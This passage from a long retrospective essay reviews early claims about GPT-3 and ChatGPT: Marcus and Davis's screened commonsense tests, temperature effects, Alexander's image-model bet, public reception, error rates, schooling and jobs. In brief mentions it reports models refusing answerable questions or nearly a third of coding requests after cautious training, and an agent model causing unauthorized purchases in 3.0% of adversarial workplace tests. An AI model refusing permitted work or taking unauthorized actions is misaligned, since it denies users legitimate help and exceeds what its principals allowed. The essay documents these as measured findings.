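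Gwern has kept editing the essay, which now refers to works from 2022 and later, so it isn't an exact record of what Gwern thought in 2020. Gwern was right about the value of larger models but badly wrong about how soon other people would see it. The essay still includes Gwern's forecast that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organizations' research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", because the idea was so unpopular. Within two years, Google and its sister company DeepMind had announced large models of their own, and the race has since come to dominate the industry.

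### The Marcus and Davis test

The best-known criticism was *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review on August 22, 2020. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who ran a robotics company, wrote it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In January, Marcus had listed simple errors by GPT-2 and suggested that it was time to invest in other approaches. He and Davis reported the same kinds of error in GPT-3. OpenAI had given access to journalists but not to them, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

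Most of Marcus and Davis's prompts were the beginnings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. It also had a lawyer with stained suit pants wear a bathing suit to court. The article prints six such failures. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world".

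Marcus and Davis published the full record separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests from about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts at two settings. At "temperature 0", GPT-3 always gives the continuation it calculates as most probable. At the other setting, which he preferred for his own work, it chooses words with some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

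They wanted hard prompts, so they first tried their ideas on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably. "We did not keep any record of those," they wrote. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

Marcus and Davis were right about the totals. GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the recorded tests, which would be 36 of 80 prompts. If it would also have handled all the dropped prompts well, as the game did, its success rate on every prompt they thought of depends on how many they dropped. If they dropped ten, the rate was 46 out of 90, or about half. If they dropped 720, it was 756 out of 800, or nearly 95%, and the published record is consistent with either number.

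Looking for hard cases is still reasonable. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters …*, defends the prompts as scientific probes that were never meant as benchmarks. Such probes can show that a weakness exists, as these did, but not how common it is. But the magazine article described major problems as "immediately evident" in every area the two had tested, and did not mention AI Dungeon. Readers had to follow a link to the full record to learn about the screening.

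### How much the settings mattered

The record also contains a result that Marcus and Davis did not discuss in the article. Of the first 21 different prompts that Summers-Stay ran at both settings, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 at temperature 0 and two at the other setting. Only one prompt, about a sparrow nesting on a sack of flour, got a good answer at both settings.

Two of the six printed failures look different once the temperature setting is considered. In one, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and at the looser setting GPT-3 continued with an unrelated story about the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature 0 the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For the dining table, the looser setting gave the better answer. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door at temperature 0, but at the looser setting it wrote that you would have to take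 the table apart. The grape juice killed the drinker at temperature 0 and made the drinker ill at the looser setting.

The marking was also debatable, arguably too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. In a story where rain had soaked the flour, GPT-3's continuation was to dry it, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because wet flour is ruined. But they accepted a story in which a child born in Barcelona has never been to Barcelona. Open-ended stories often have no single right continuation, so the marks depend a lot on how charitable the marker is.

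Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was an unreliable source of advice, since it could give a sensible answer at one setting and nonsense at another. But the sensible answers count against their stronger claim, that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". They inferred this from its failures, although its successes needed explaining too.

### What a failed prompt can show

On July 18, a month before the article, a MetaFilter user passed on Gwern's reminder: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or setting had nearly always worked in the end.

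GPT-3 continues text, and what it writes depends on the kind of text it appears to be continuing. A story in which someone with a blocked nose absentmindedly mixes grape juice into a drink and swallows it resembles a story about poisoning. A human novelist might also kill the character, while knowing that grape juice is harmless. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Nobody should take medical advice from a system that works this way, but one bad answer from it is also weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information.

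Users documented several results that countered earlier criticism. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes a rerun of questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, such as how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 handled all of them well after a prompt told it that it was talking to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. In another case, nostalgebraist had written that GPT-3 was unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned models on WiC, a task in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A reader replied under the post that a user named Matt Brockman had closed half the gap with better prompts alone.

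Marcus and Davis had expected this reply and published their own example of a new prompt reversing GPT-3's answer. They put the grape juice story into a long prompt that explained the task and offered two answers, dangerous or safe, and GPT-3 chose "safe". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random guess would be right half the time. Their main objection was that a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer, and someone who already knows the answer has no need to ask.

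Sampling settings can also mislead testers. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature 0, GPT-3 gives the same wrong answer every time if the most likely continuation is wrong. This can happen even when sampling several answers and keeping the best-ranked one would nearly always find the right answer. A tester who sees the same mistake ten times might count it as ten pieces of evidence instead of one.

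Gwern's slogan goes a little too far in both directions. One success doesn't prove that a model has an ability, as GPT-3's lucky sum of two eight-digit numbers showed, and repeated failures are some evidence that it doesn't. Suppose that a model with the ability gives a good answer to 60% of sensible prompts, while a model without it gets 5% right by luck (both figures are invented). Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the ability is there should lower that to about 30% after one failure, and to about 1% after five failures on quite different prompts. A single success would instead raise it to 92%. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, but a determined search that finds nothing is strong evidence too, provided the prompts are varied, because five failures on prompts with the same flaw are little more evidence than one.

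Gwern was arguing about whether GPT-3 could ever do a task, while Marcus and Davis were arguing about whether anyone could rely on it. A few failures on ordinary prompts weaken a claim that the model is reliable, even if a skilled user can get it to succeed.

Summers-Stay later tested this more carefully with Bonial and Voss. In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (2021), they kept one passage fixed, varied the type of question, and found that GPT-3's accuracy depended on the type. This result is more useful than a list of bad mistakes or successes because users can learn from it where to be careful.

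### Later versions and the same prompts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested Marcus's examples. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) describes a cycle in which someone shows off a new AI, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails, and a bigger model does those tasks a year or two later. Alexander ran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. He then ran the six failures published in 2020 and gave the model 4.5 out of 6.

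These results came from a successor to the GPT-3 of 2020, so they are not direct evidence about the original model. Alexander called the successor an advanced version, and Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further, partly with reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs).

Alexander also showed that wording affected the new model's answers. Marcus had expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to end with "English", but the model wrote "Spanish". Alexander defended this because Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he instead asked what the first language of someone from Trenton would most likely be, the model answered English. In a story about someone who leaves their keys in a bar and goes home, the model had put the keys in a purse. When Alexander asked directly where the keys would be, it answered that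 they were in the bar.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by rerunning their whole list, this time 80 prompts, on a newer version, text-davinci-002. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45% in 2020. The new version produced far fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject, but it failed some prompts that the old one had got right. One prompt asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join. The 2020 version gave the correct answer, seven, while the 2022 version gave five.

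They objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but never decline. The objection is sound, and their own record strengthens it. Alexander's four clear successes included the lemonade and the dining table. The 2020 model had already managed both at its other setting, so at least two of the four successes could have happened without any improvement.

The comparison between 45% and 50% is also flawed, because the 2020 figure mixes two temperature settings, while the 2022 test used only 0.7, the looser of the two. On the 21 prompts discussed above, the later version scored 8, which is a large improvement on GPT-3's 2 at temperature 0.7 in 2020 but a large decline from its 14 at temperature 0. These prompts are only about a quarter of the list, and the later version wrote longer answers, which gave the markers more to object to. They failed one answer that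 they called fine except for a suggestion that the diner ask for a fork. The rerun is better evidence than Alexander's six prompts, but it doesn't show that progress had been slight.

That spring, a new prompting method raised GPT-3's scores considerably on some well-known sets of problems. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" makes the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), accepts this but reports that the method failed on Davis's first try. Davis asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that someone must bury the cow and a new one must be born, and gave nine months as the answer.

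The cow example has the same weakness as the older ones. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis says that some replies to his cow prompts were correct or acceptable, and that his published selection was "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He also left out about ten correct answers to another story. The cow example therefore shows that step-by-step prompting can fail, but not how often it does.

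*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports that in 2023 GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had put these famous examples into the training data. Another person reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Two rewordings can't rule this out, but they make it less likely that GPT-4 had simply memorized the answers.

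### Alexander's bet and Marcus's reply

The bet in the title of Alexander's post was about pictures, not these prompts. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things a user listed but often combined them wrongly. When someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought fixing this would need something close to human-level AI. Alexander bet him $100 that it would be fixed before then.

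Their bet used five prompts, including a raven with a key in its mouth, perched on a woman's shoulder, and a llama with a bell on its tail. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. This tested whether a model could draw a scene correctly at all, since a model that got a scene right only one time in ten would still have about a 65% chance of passing on that prompt.

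| Date | Model | Prompts passed, of five | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Professional raters; Alexander had claimed 3 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Head of the rating company |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern, the agreed judge |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won his AI bet in three months. Readers objected, the raters sided with them, and he withdrew the claim. The dispute is a good argument for agreeing on a judge beforehand. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) reports that GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. He now thinks the raters were right to reject the earlier models, which got some scenes right by coincidence.

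Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered combining parts into wholes, since the five prompts had been public for three years and might have entered the training data. When he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour.

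Marcus had made this argument in 2022, when he wrote that it matters whether the general type of failure persists, not whether a particular string of words still produces it. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. The two men agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Alexander ended his victory post with a picture of his own that GPT-4o couldn't get right.

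Marcus and Alexander disagree about what the remaining failures mean. Marcus thinks they show that language models have no real model of the world unless engineers combine them with systems that manipulate symbols. Alexander thinks understanding consists of matching deeper and deeper patterns, so the failures should keep moving to harder tasks. So far, they have. In 2022 the best image model failed to draw a fox wearing lipstick, and by 2025 Marcus was using a crowded stage as his test. This fits Alexander's view better, but it doesn't refute Marcus, who said in 2022 that breaking a later model might take three paragraphs instead of one. However, no test could count against Marcus's view if every new success is treated as a patch and every new failure as proof of the underlying problem.

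Marcus made a testable version of the claim in July 2025, when he predicted that clear failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. As of December 2026, that deadline is a year away.

The scaling argument is harder to judge now than it was in 2020, because new models differ from old ones in more than size. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post from February 2025, argues that the newer "reasoning" models do much better on the tasks Marcus lists because they can check their own work. It describes them as language models with much additional reinforcement learning. This supports Gwern's view that GPT-3's approach had much room to improve, but gives less support to the idea that size alone would be enough.

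### Who changed their minds

nostalgebraist later reviewed the "disappointing paper" post in public, point by point. Most of the criticisms still seemed right, especially the complaint that calling few-shot prompting a kind of learning had caused confusion. nostalgebraist now put more of the blame on the paper, which had spent its pages matching older models on standard tests when GPT-3 could probably have done something new.

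nostalgebraist retracted other parts of the criticism, including the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting paper of its type one could imagine in 2020. nostalgebraist now called that claim "just wrong, even as hyperbole", because it was valuable to learn what happens at such a size even if the answer is nothing special. nostalgebraist also admitted to having treated it as settled that large models are basically like small ones, when it wasn't.

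The most interesting mistake nostalgebraist admitted was assuming that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting only as a way to study the model, because "obviously" nobody would use it for practical work. OpenAI then sold access to GPT-3 for that use, which "blindsided" nostalgebraist. An expert who understood the technology well had misjudged what people would want from it. Convenience mattered more than the last few points of accuracy, at least to people who would never have prepared a training set.

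Others at first revised their views in the opposite direction. Gwern had expected diminishing returns but abandoned that view when the results came out. One of nostalgebraist's readers reported that GPT-3 raised their confidence from 60% to 90% that larger models would keep improving. The same reader's estimate that some form of transformative AI was less than five years away rose only from about 20% to 30%. People in these debates rarely put numbers on a change of mind, and these numbers show that someone could be impressed by GPT-3 without expecting transformative AI right away.

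### Dated claims and verdicts

| Date | Claim | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 is a bigger GPT-2 with much the same design (nostalgebraist) | The system | Held |
| 2020 | People will always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting as a tool (nostalgebraist) | The approach | Failed |
| 2020 | Much larger models will be worth building (Gwern) | Successors | Held |
| 2020 | Intelligence is just simple networks at a large enough scale (Gwern) | The approach | Still open |
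| 2020 | GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race (Gwern) | Adoption | Failed |
| July 2020 | A failure proves only that the prompt did not work (*GPT-3: Using Fiction*) | The system, better used | Partly held; true of many single failures, but not of a long and varied search |
| August 2020 | GPT-3 is not a reliable interpreter of the world (Marcus and Davis) | The system | Held |
| August 2020 | GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing more (Marcus and Davis) | How the system works | Still open |
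| June 2022 | An image model will pass three of five set prompts by June 2025 (Alexander) | Successors | Held |
| July 2025 | Clear failures at combining parts will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus) | Successors | Still open |

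## How do the first reactions to ChatGPT read four years later?

Most people who formed an opinion of GPT-3 in 2020 had never used it. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page that anyone could use after opening an account. Within four months, teachers, programmers, columnists and rival researchers had publicly predicted how it would affect schools, jobs and search engines.

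### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an updated GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. GPT-3 only continued text, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to reply as an assistant would and described the method in the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022).

Human trainers first wrote out conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Then the model wrote several replies to the same message and the trainers ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. Finally, ChatGPT wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had already used the method on InstructGPT in January 2022, and mainly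 added conversations for ChatGPT.

The reward model measures what people like, which is not always what is true. OpenAI admitted that this stage of training had no "source of truth", and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. The written examples also caused problems, because the trainers and the model knew different things. If, hypothetically, a trainer looked up the date of an obscure battle and wrote it into an example, a model that had never learned the date might learn only to state dates confidently.

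Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. A history of the launch reposted by TechYes (2024) describes a staff poll in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and others called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes a passage from *The Atlantic* about a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. ChatGPT reached a million in five days. These accounts came out a year or more after the launch, but its makers had already expressed surprise in March 2023, when Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. One of them, Jan Leike, said of its popularity, "honestly, we don't understand."

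Critics also misjudged the demand. In December 2022, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his student Sayash Kapoor wrote in Normal Tech's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* that it was "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation. They noted that GPT-3 had been out for two and a half years without producing a mainstream application, except perhaps GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. But a year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly users, according to The Conversation, and Willison (2025) reports 800 million monthly users by November 2025.

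GPT-3's record was a poor guide to how the public would receive ChatGPT because OpenAI had sold GPT-3 to software developers. John Schulman, another of ChatGPT's makers, told Heaven that it scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests but was "more accessible and usable." People who judged ChatGPT by its abilities alone had no reason to expect its reception to differ from GPT-3's. nostalgebraist had similarly underrated convenience when judging GPT-3.

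### What early users posted

Famous people accounted for a small part of the reaction. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, collected 10,732 unique English tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between December 5 and 7, 2022. Software sorted the tweets into nine topics by which words often occurred together, and the researchers drew 100 at random from each topic. Two researchers labeled each sampled tweet as positive, negative or neutral and settled disagreements by discussion.

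| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and creativity | 92% | – |
| Language abilities | 83% | 14% |
| Software development | 81% | 6% |
| Chatbot intelligence | 78% | 20% |
| Business | 75% | 5% |
| Future careers | 75% | 16% |
| Search engines | 54% | 15% |
| Education | 52% | 32% |
| Testing it with questions | 38% | 22% |

People were happiest when they asked ChatGPT for a poem or a scene from *Friends* in Shakespeare's style, where no answer could be wrong, and least happy when they set out to check its answers. One user, for example, wanted chemistry answers in grams and got them in moles. With 100 tweets per topic, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom topics is far too large for that.

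Narayanan and Kapoor had arrived at nearly the same pattern by reasoning. They argued that a chatbot unable to tell truth from falsehood is still useful where truth doesn't matter, as in fiction, and where the user can easily check the answer, as in debugging code. They also included translation, because the training text contains the same material in several languages. Their argument explains why programmers were so pleased with a system that was often wrong.

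A larger study found less enthusiasm. Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered 334,808 tweets in 61 languages from the first ten weeks for *ChatGPT*, and used a program to label 30% as positive, 52% as neutral and 18% as negative. They checked 40 labels by hand and found nine wrong, mostly through confusion with the neutral class. The two studies differ in their dates, languages and labeling, so neither "92% positive" nor "30% positive" can be taken as the public's opinion of ChatGPT. People who tweet about a new program in its first week are also not representative of the public. The most common occupations in Haque and colleagues' sample were software, academic work and study.

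Average weekly sentiment fell only a little, from about 1.15 to 1.10 on Leiter and colleagues' scale, where 0 is negative and 2 is positive. They also read 20 negative tweets from January and found that 13 expressed frustration with the model. The complaints included worries about factual errors. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, tracked tweets until June and found that negative ones were becoming less common. Both findings could be true if people were getting used to ChatGPT, since Leiter and colleagues saw the share of neutral tweets grow.

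One programmer on the forum Hacker News called ChatGPT "a plausible idiot" after it repeatedly failed to convert 32 to binary, giving answers like 0100 instead of 100000. Another user invented medical cases for it and was impressed when it recognized ciguatera, a kind of fish poisoning, though it couldn't tell several shellfish toxins apart. A third was starting a jigsaw puzzle company and took about half the text on its website from ChatGPT. These reports don't conflict, because each person had tried a different task. The users disagreed only when they generalized from their own results.

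### "Fluent bullshit"

The best early criticism was about errors. *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine* (Malik, 2022), an *Observer* column published on December 11, reported that ChatGPT could write top-grade essays but would also say that nine women can produce a baby in one month and that crushed glass is a useful health supplement. Anyone can spot those errors, but Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* reproduced one that only someone who already knew about military uniforms would notice. When someone painting a scene from the Napoleonic Wars asked what color the Royal Marines' uniforms were, ChatGPT recommended dark blue, although most of them wore red.

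Narayanan and Kapoor took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth. In their view, the trouble with ChatGPT was that it made errors in a style that hid them. They had asked it basic questions about information security, Narayanan's field, and most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, largely agreed. On December 10 he wrote that ChatGPT was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness" and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. VentureBeat (2023), which quotes the post, also mentions that New York lawyers got into trouble by using ChatGPT in its first six months.

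Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with it because too few were correct (*Temporary policy*, 2022). The site's moderators explained, in a passage Willison (2022) quotes, that the answers usually looked good, took almost no effort to write and had arrived in the thousands. Finding the mistakes took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers couldn't keep up.

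The ban came in the same week that 81% of the sampled tweets about programming were positive. Programmers with a broken program could run ChatGPT's suggestion and see at once whether it worked, so its error rate was only a nuisance to them. The same error rate was ruinous for moderators, who had to judge answers to other people's problems, often without being able to run anything.

All four were accurate for the ChatGPT of December 2022. Measurements give mixed evidence on whether the judgments also describe today's models.

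OpenAI reports low error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to resemble real conversations. According to AIGazine's summary of the company's system card, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, as graded by another AI model with web access. The second figure matters more to a reader, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about a 15% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.992^20).

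Accuracy did not improve with every version. GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. In May 2026 The Verge reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's new default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations users had flagged for mistakes.

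Harder tests give much higher error rates. *HalluScore* (2026) used Arabic questions chosen because they tend to produce false answers. Claude Sonnet gave factually false answers to 36% of them, and OpenAI's o3 to more than 80%.

Models that write code made almost no progress in avoiding references to software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages each one named did not exist. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. The five models tested in 2026 did not include the strongest ones of late that year, so the result may not apply to those.

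GPT-5.4-mini also illustrates the difficulty OpenAI described at the launch. Of the five models, it had the highest share of invented packages among those it named, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

How often a language model makes things up depends on the questions it is asked. A model that gets fewer than one claim in a hundred wrong on everyday questions may get a third of its answers wrong on questions chosen to expose its errors. The 2026 review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* still lists false statements among the limits that recur in every generation. Malik's forecast that the next version would make fewer errors but be more persuasive seems about right. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected for the same reason that even experts would find mistakes harder to spot. That is plausible, since rare errors in good prose are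 easy to miss, but a falling error rate does not confirm it.

### Was it new, and what could it never do?

In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" but "nicely done", as BGR reported. Nieman Lab's *Is text-generating AI an industry killer or just another wave of hype?* (2023) quotes him as calling it "nothing revolutionary." LeCun worked for a competitor, and many people took his remarks as grumbling, but ChatGPT's makers said much the same. Liam Fedus told Heaven that they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance", and Leike said that it was not a fundamentally more capable model than its predecessors. LeCun was right about the technology, which was built from familiar parts. But he was wrong if "revolutionary" also covers effects on the world, because hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT.

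Some critics on Hacker News went further and thought the approach was reaching its limits. One argued that this was why nobody had seen GPT-4 yet. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

Malik thought better models would still lack a grasp of meaning. A computer manipulates symbols, he wrote, but nothing in its program specifies what they mean. To illustrate the argument, Bill Benzon, a commenter at Language Log, imagined replacing every word in the training text with a colored bead, always using the same color for the same word, and training a model on the strings of beads. The model would learn to extend the strings as well as it would extend text, although a human would see only a jumble of colors.

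The thought experiment shows that a text model is trained on words without any link to the things they refer to, but not how much the model can learn from the patterns alone. If a string of beads, translated back into words, turned out to be the correct solution to a hard problem, Benzon's description of the training would still be accurate. Like Searle's argument about Watson, the claim about meaning can't be refuted by anything a model does, so it remains open.

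The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT differently in his February 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the gaps are filled with guesses when someone opens the picture. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT had similarly kept the gist of the web's text but lost the exact words, so its false statements were like the smudges in a compressed photograph. This is a good account of why ChatGPT gave a plausible but wrong color for the Royal Marines' uniforms.

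Chiang also saw how the comparison could fail. The most efficient way to compress a long list of sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic, and a program that did so would have learned something beyond the list. He thought GPT-3's trouble with large numbers showed that it hadn't learned those rules. He also suggested that if a company wouldn't use a model's text to train the next model, perhaps readers shouldn't trust that text either. By this standard, text from ChatGPT's predecessors was already partly good enough, since OpenAI had let its human trainers use a model's suggestions when writing their examples.

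In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay published on March 8, 2023, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but not explain. This was the most sweeping of the early claims about the programs' limits. A person who understands why an apple falls can also say what would happen without gravity and rule out what is impossible. In their view, a program that learns from patterns in data cannot tell the possible from the impossible.

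One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to," which means that other people can't reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to others, by analogy with similar-looking sentences. They printed no reply from ChatGPT, although they could have got one in a minute, so the example was a prediction, not a test result.

Mathematics is a fair place to check the essay's larger claim, because a proof shows that something must be so or that it can't be, which the essay said these programs couldn't do. ChatGPT was poor at this. Leiter and colleagues noted in February 2023 that it couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and said that the model had already helped solve long-standing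 open problems.

Chiang's comparison still suits the ChatGPT he wrote about, but it doesn't fit these successors, because a compressed copy of the web can't contain a solution that nobody has written down. The *Times* essay made a claim about a kind of program, so later programs of that kind count as evidence against it. A defender of the essay could reply that the newer models are a different kind, since OpenAI trains them by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, which is a good deal more than predicting text. But ChatGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and the essay made no exception for it, so the claim has failed as a statement about what machine learning could ever do.

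Language Log supported a more practical doubt that Gary Marcus had raised eight days before the launch. He argued that a language model produces words, not actions, and that nobody knew how to turn its sentences reliably into commands for a device. He said a product dependable enough for millions of homes was still "a long, long way away." GPT-6 Astra can now operate a browser and office software, so the first obstacle is gone. Reliability has improved but is still imperfect. In workplace tests designed to trip it up, Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 3.0% of cases under its usual instructions, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Marcus gave no date, so his forecast is hard to judge.

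### The end of the school essay

Education divided early users more than any other topic in Haque and colleagues' sample, but headlines were less divided. *The Atlantic* published Stephen Marche's "The College Essay Is Dead" on December 6, 2022, and Daniel Herman's "ChatGPT Will End High-School English" three days later. The cognitive scientist Tim Kietzmann also wrote that "essays are dead."

Narayanan and Kapoor thought it silly to say that universities were doomed, but they welcomed the death of the homework essay as good for learning. Malik cited the writer John Warner, who thought that ChatGPT's good grades mostly reflected what schools reward. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a February 17 post on a historian's blog, judged only the ChatGPT of that month. It concluded that the effects on teaching were almost entirely negative but "less profound than one might think."

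One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article, an associate professor at a business school, gave ChatGPT three or four years of his own exam questions. It failed the clear majority, though it might have earned a C on one. He expected it would soon do just well enough to pass a bachelor's course at an average university, and he thought many students who only wanted a diploma would use it. His forecast was more useful than the headlines because he specified a level of study and a likely group of users.

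Students did take it up. In early 2025, a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that nearly all undergraduates were using AI tools and most were using them for assessed work. Use for assessed work includes everything from having a concept explained to having the whole essay written, so the survey result doesn't measure cheating.

Some early users were sure that software would catch cheating. Haque and colleagues found that many believed ChatGPT itself was very good at recognizing text written by AI. That belief didn't last. OpenAI released a detection tool in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because it was not accurate enough.

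Another tweet in the sample predicted that students would use ChatGPT to write essays "confidently yet they learn nothing." *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested a similar worry in mathematics. High-school students in Turkey who practiced with a GPT-4 chatbot solved more practice problems than their classmates but did worse on a later exam without it. Instead of giving answers, a second version gave hints prepared with teachers, and it largely avoided the harm. The tweet overstated the risk, but the risk was real and depended on how the chatbot was set up.

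Universities still assign essays and high schools still teach English, despite headlines announcing the end of both. But an essay written at home is now much weaker evidence that a student can write. That is a problem with a method of assessment, which teachers can replace with supervised exams or conversations about the work.

### Jobs

On December 5, 2022, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote that ChatGPT could be "the beginning of the end of all white-collar knowledge work" (quoted by Wladawsky-Berger), but he gave no date for this. A programmer on Hacker News was more definite and expected people to lose their jobs at an astonishing rate "in some kinds of companies in the coming years", starting with firms that do cheap, routine coding. Others replied that better tools had always increased the demand for programmers.

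Most people who tweeted about careers were cheerful, and many expected ChatGPT to make workers more productive. This was the easiest forecast to test, and it has held up well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished faster, and evaluators rated their work more highly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support agents who got suggestions from an AI assistant resolved more problems per hour, and that the least experienced agents gained the most. That assistant used an earlier OpenAI model, not ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence for AI assistance in general than for ChatGPT itself.

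A company whose staff answer more calls per hour can cut staff, take more calls or let customers wait less, so faster work doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish payroll records for 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed, including software developers, journalists and customer-support workers. Chatbots were in wide use by 2024, but they found no significant effect on earnings or working hours in any of the 11 occupations.

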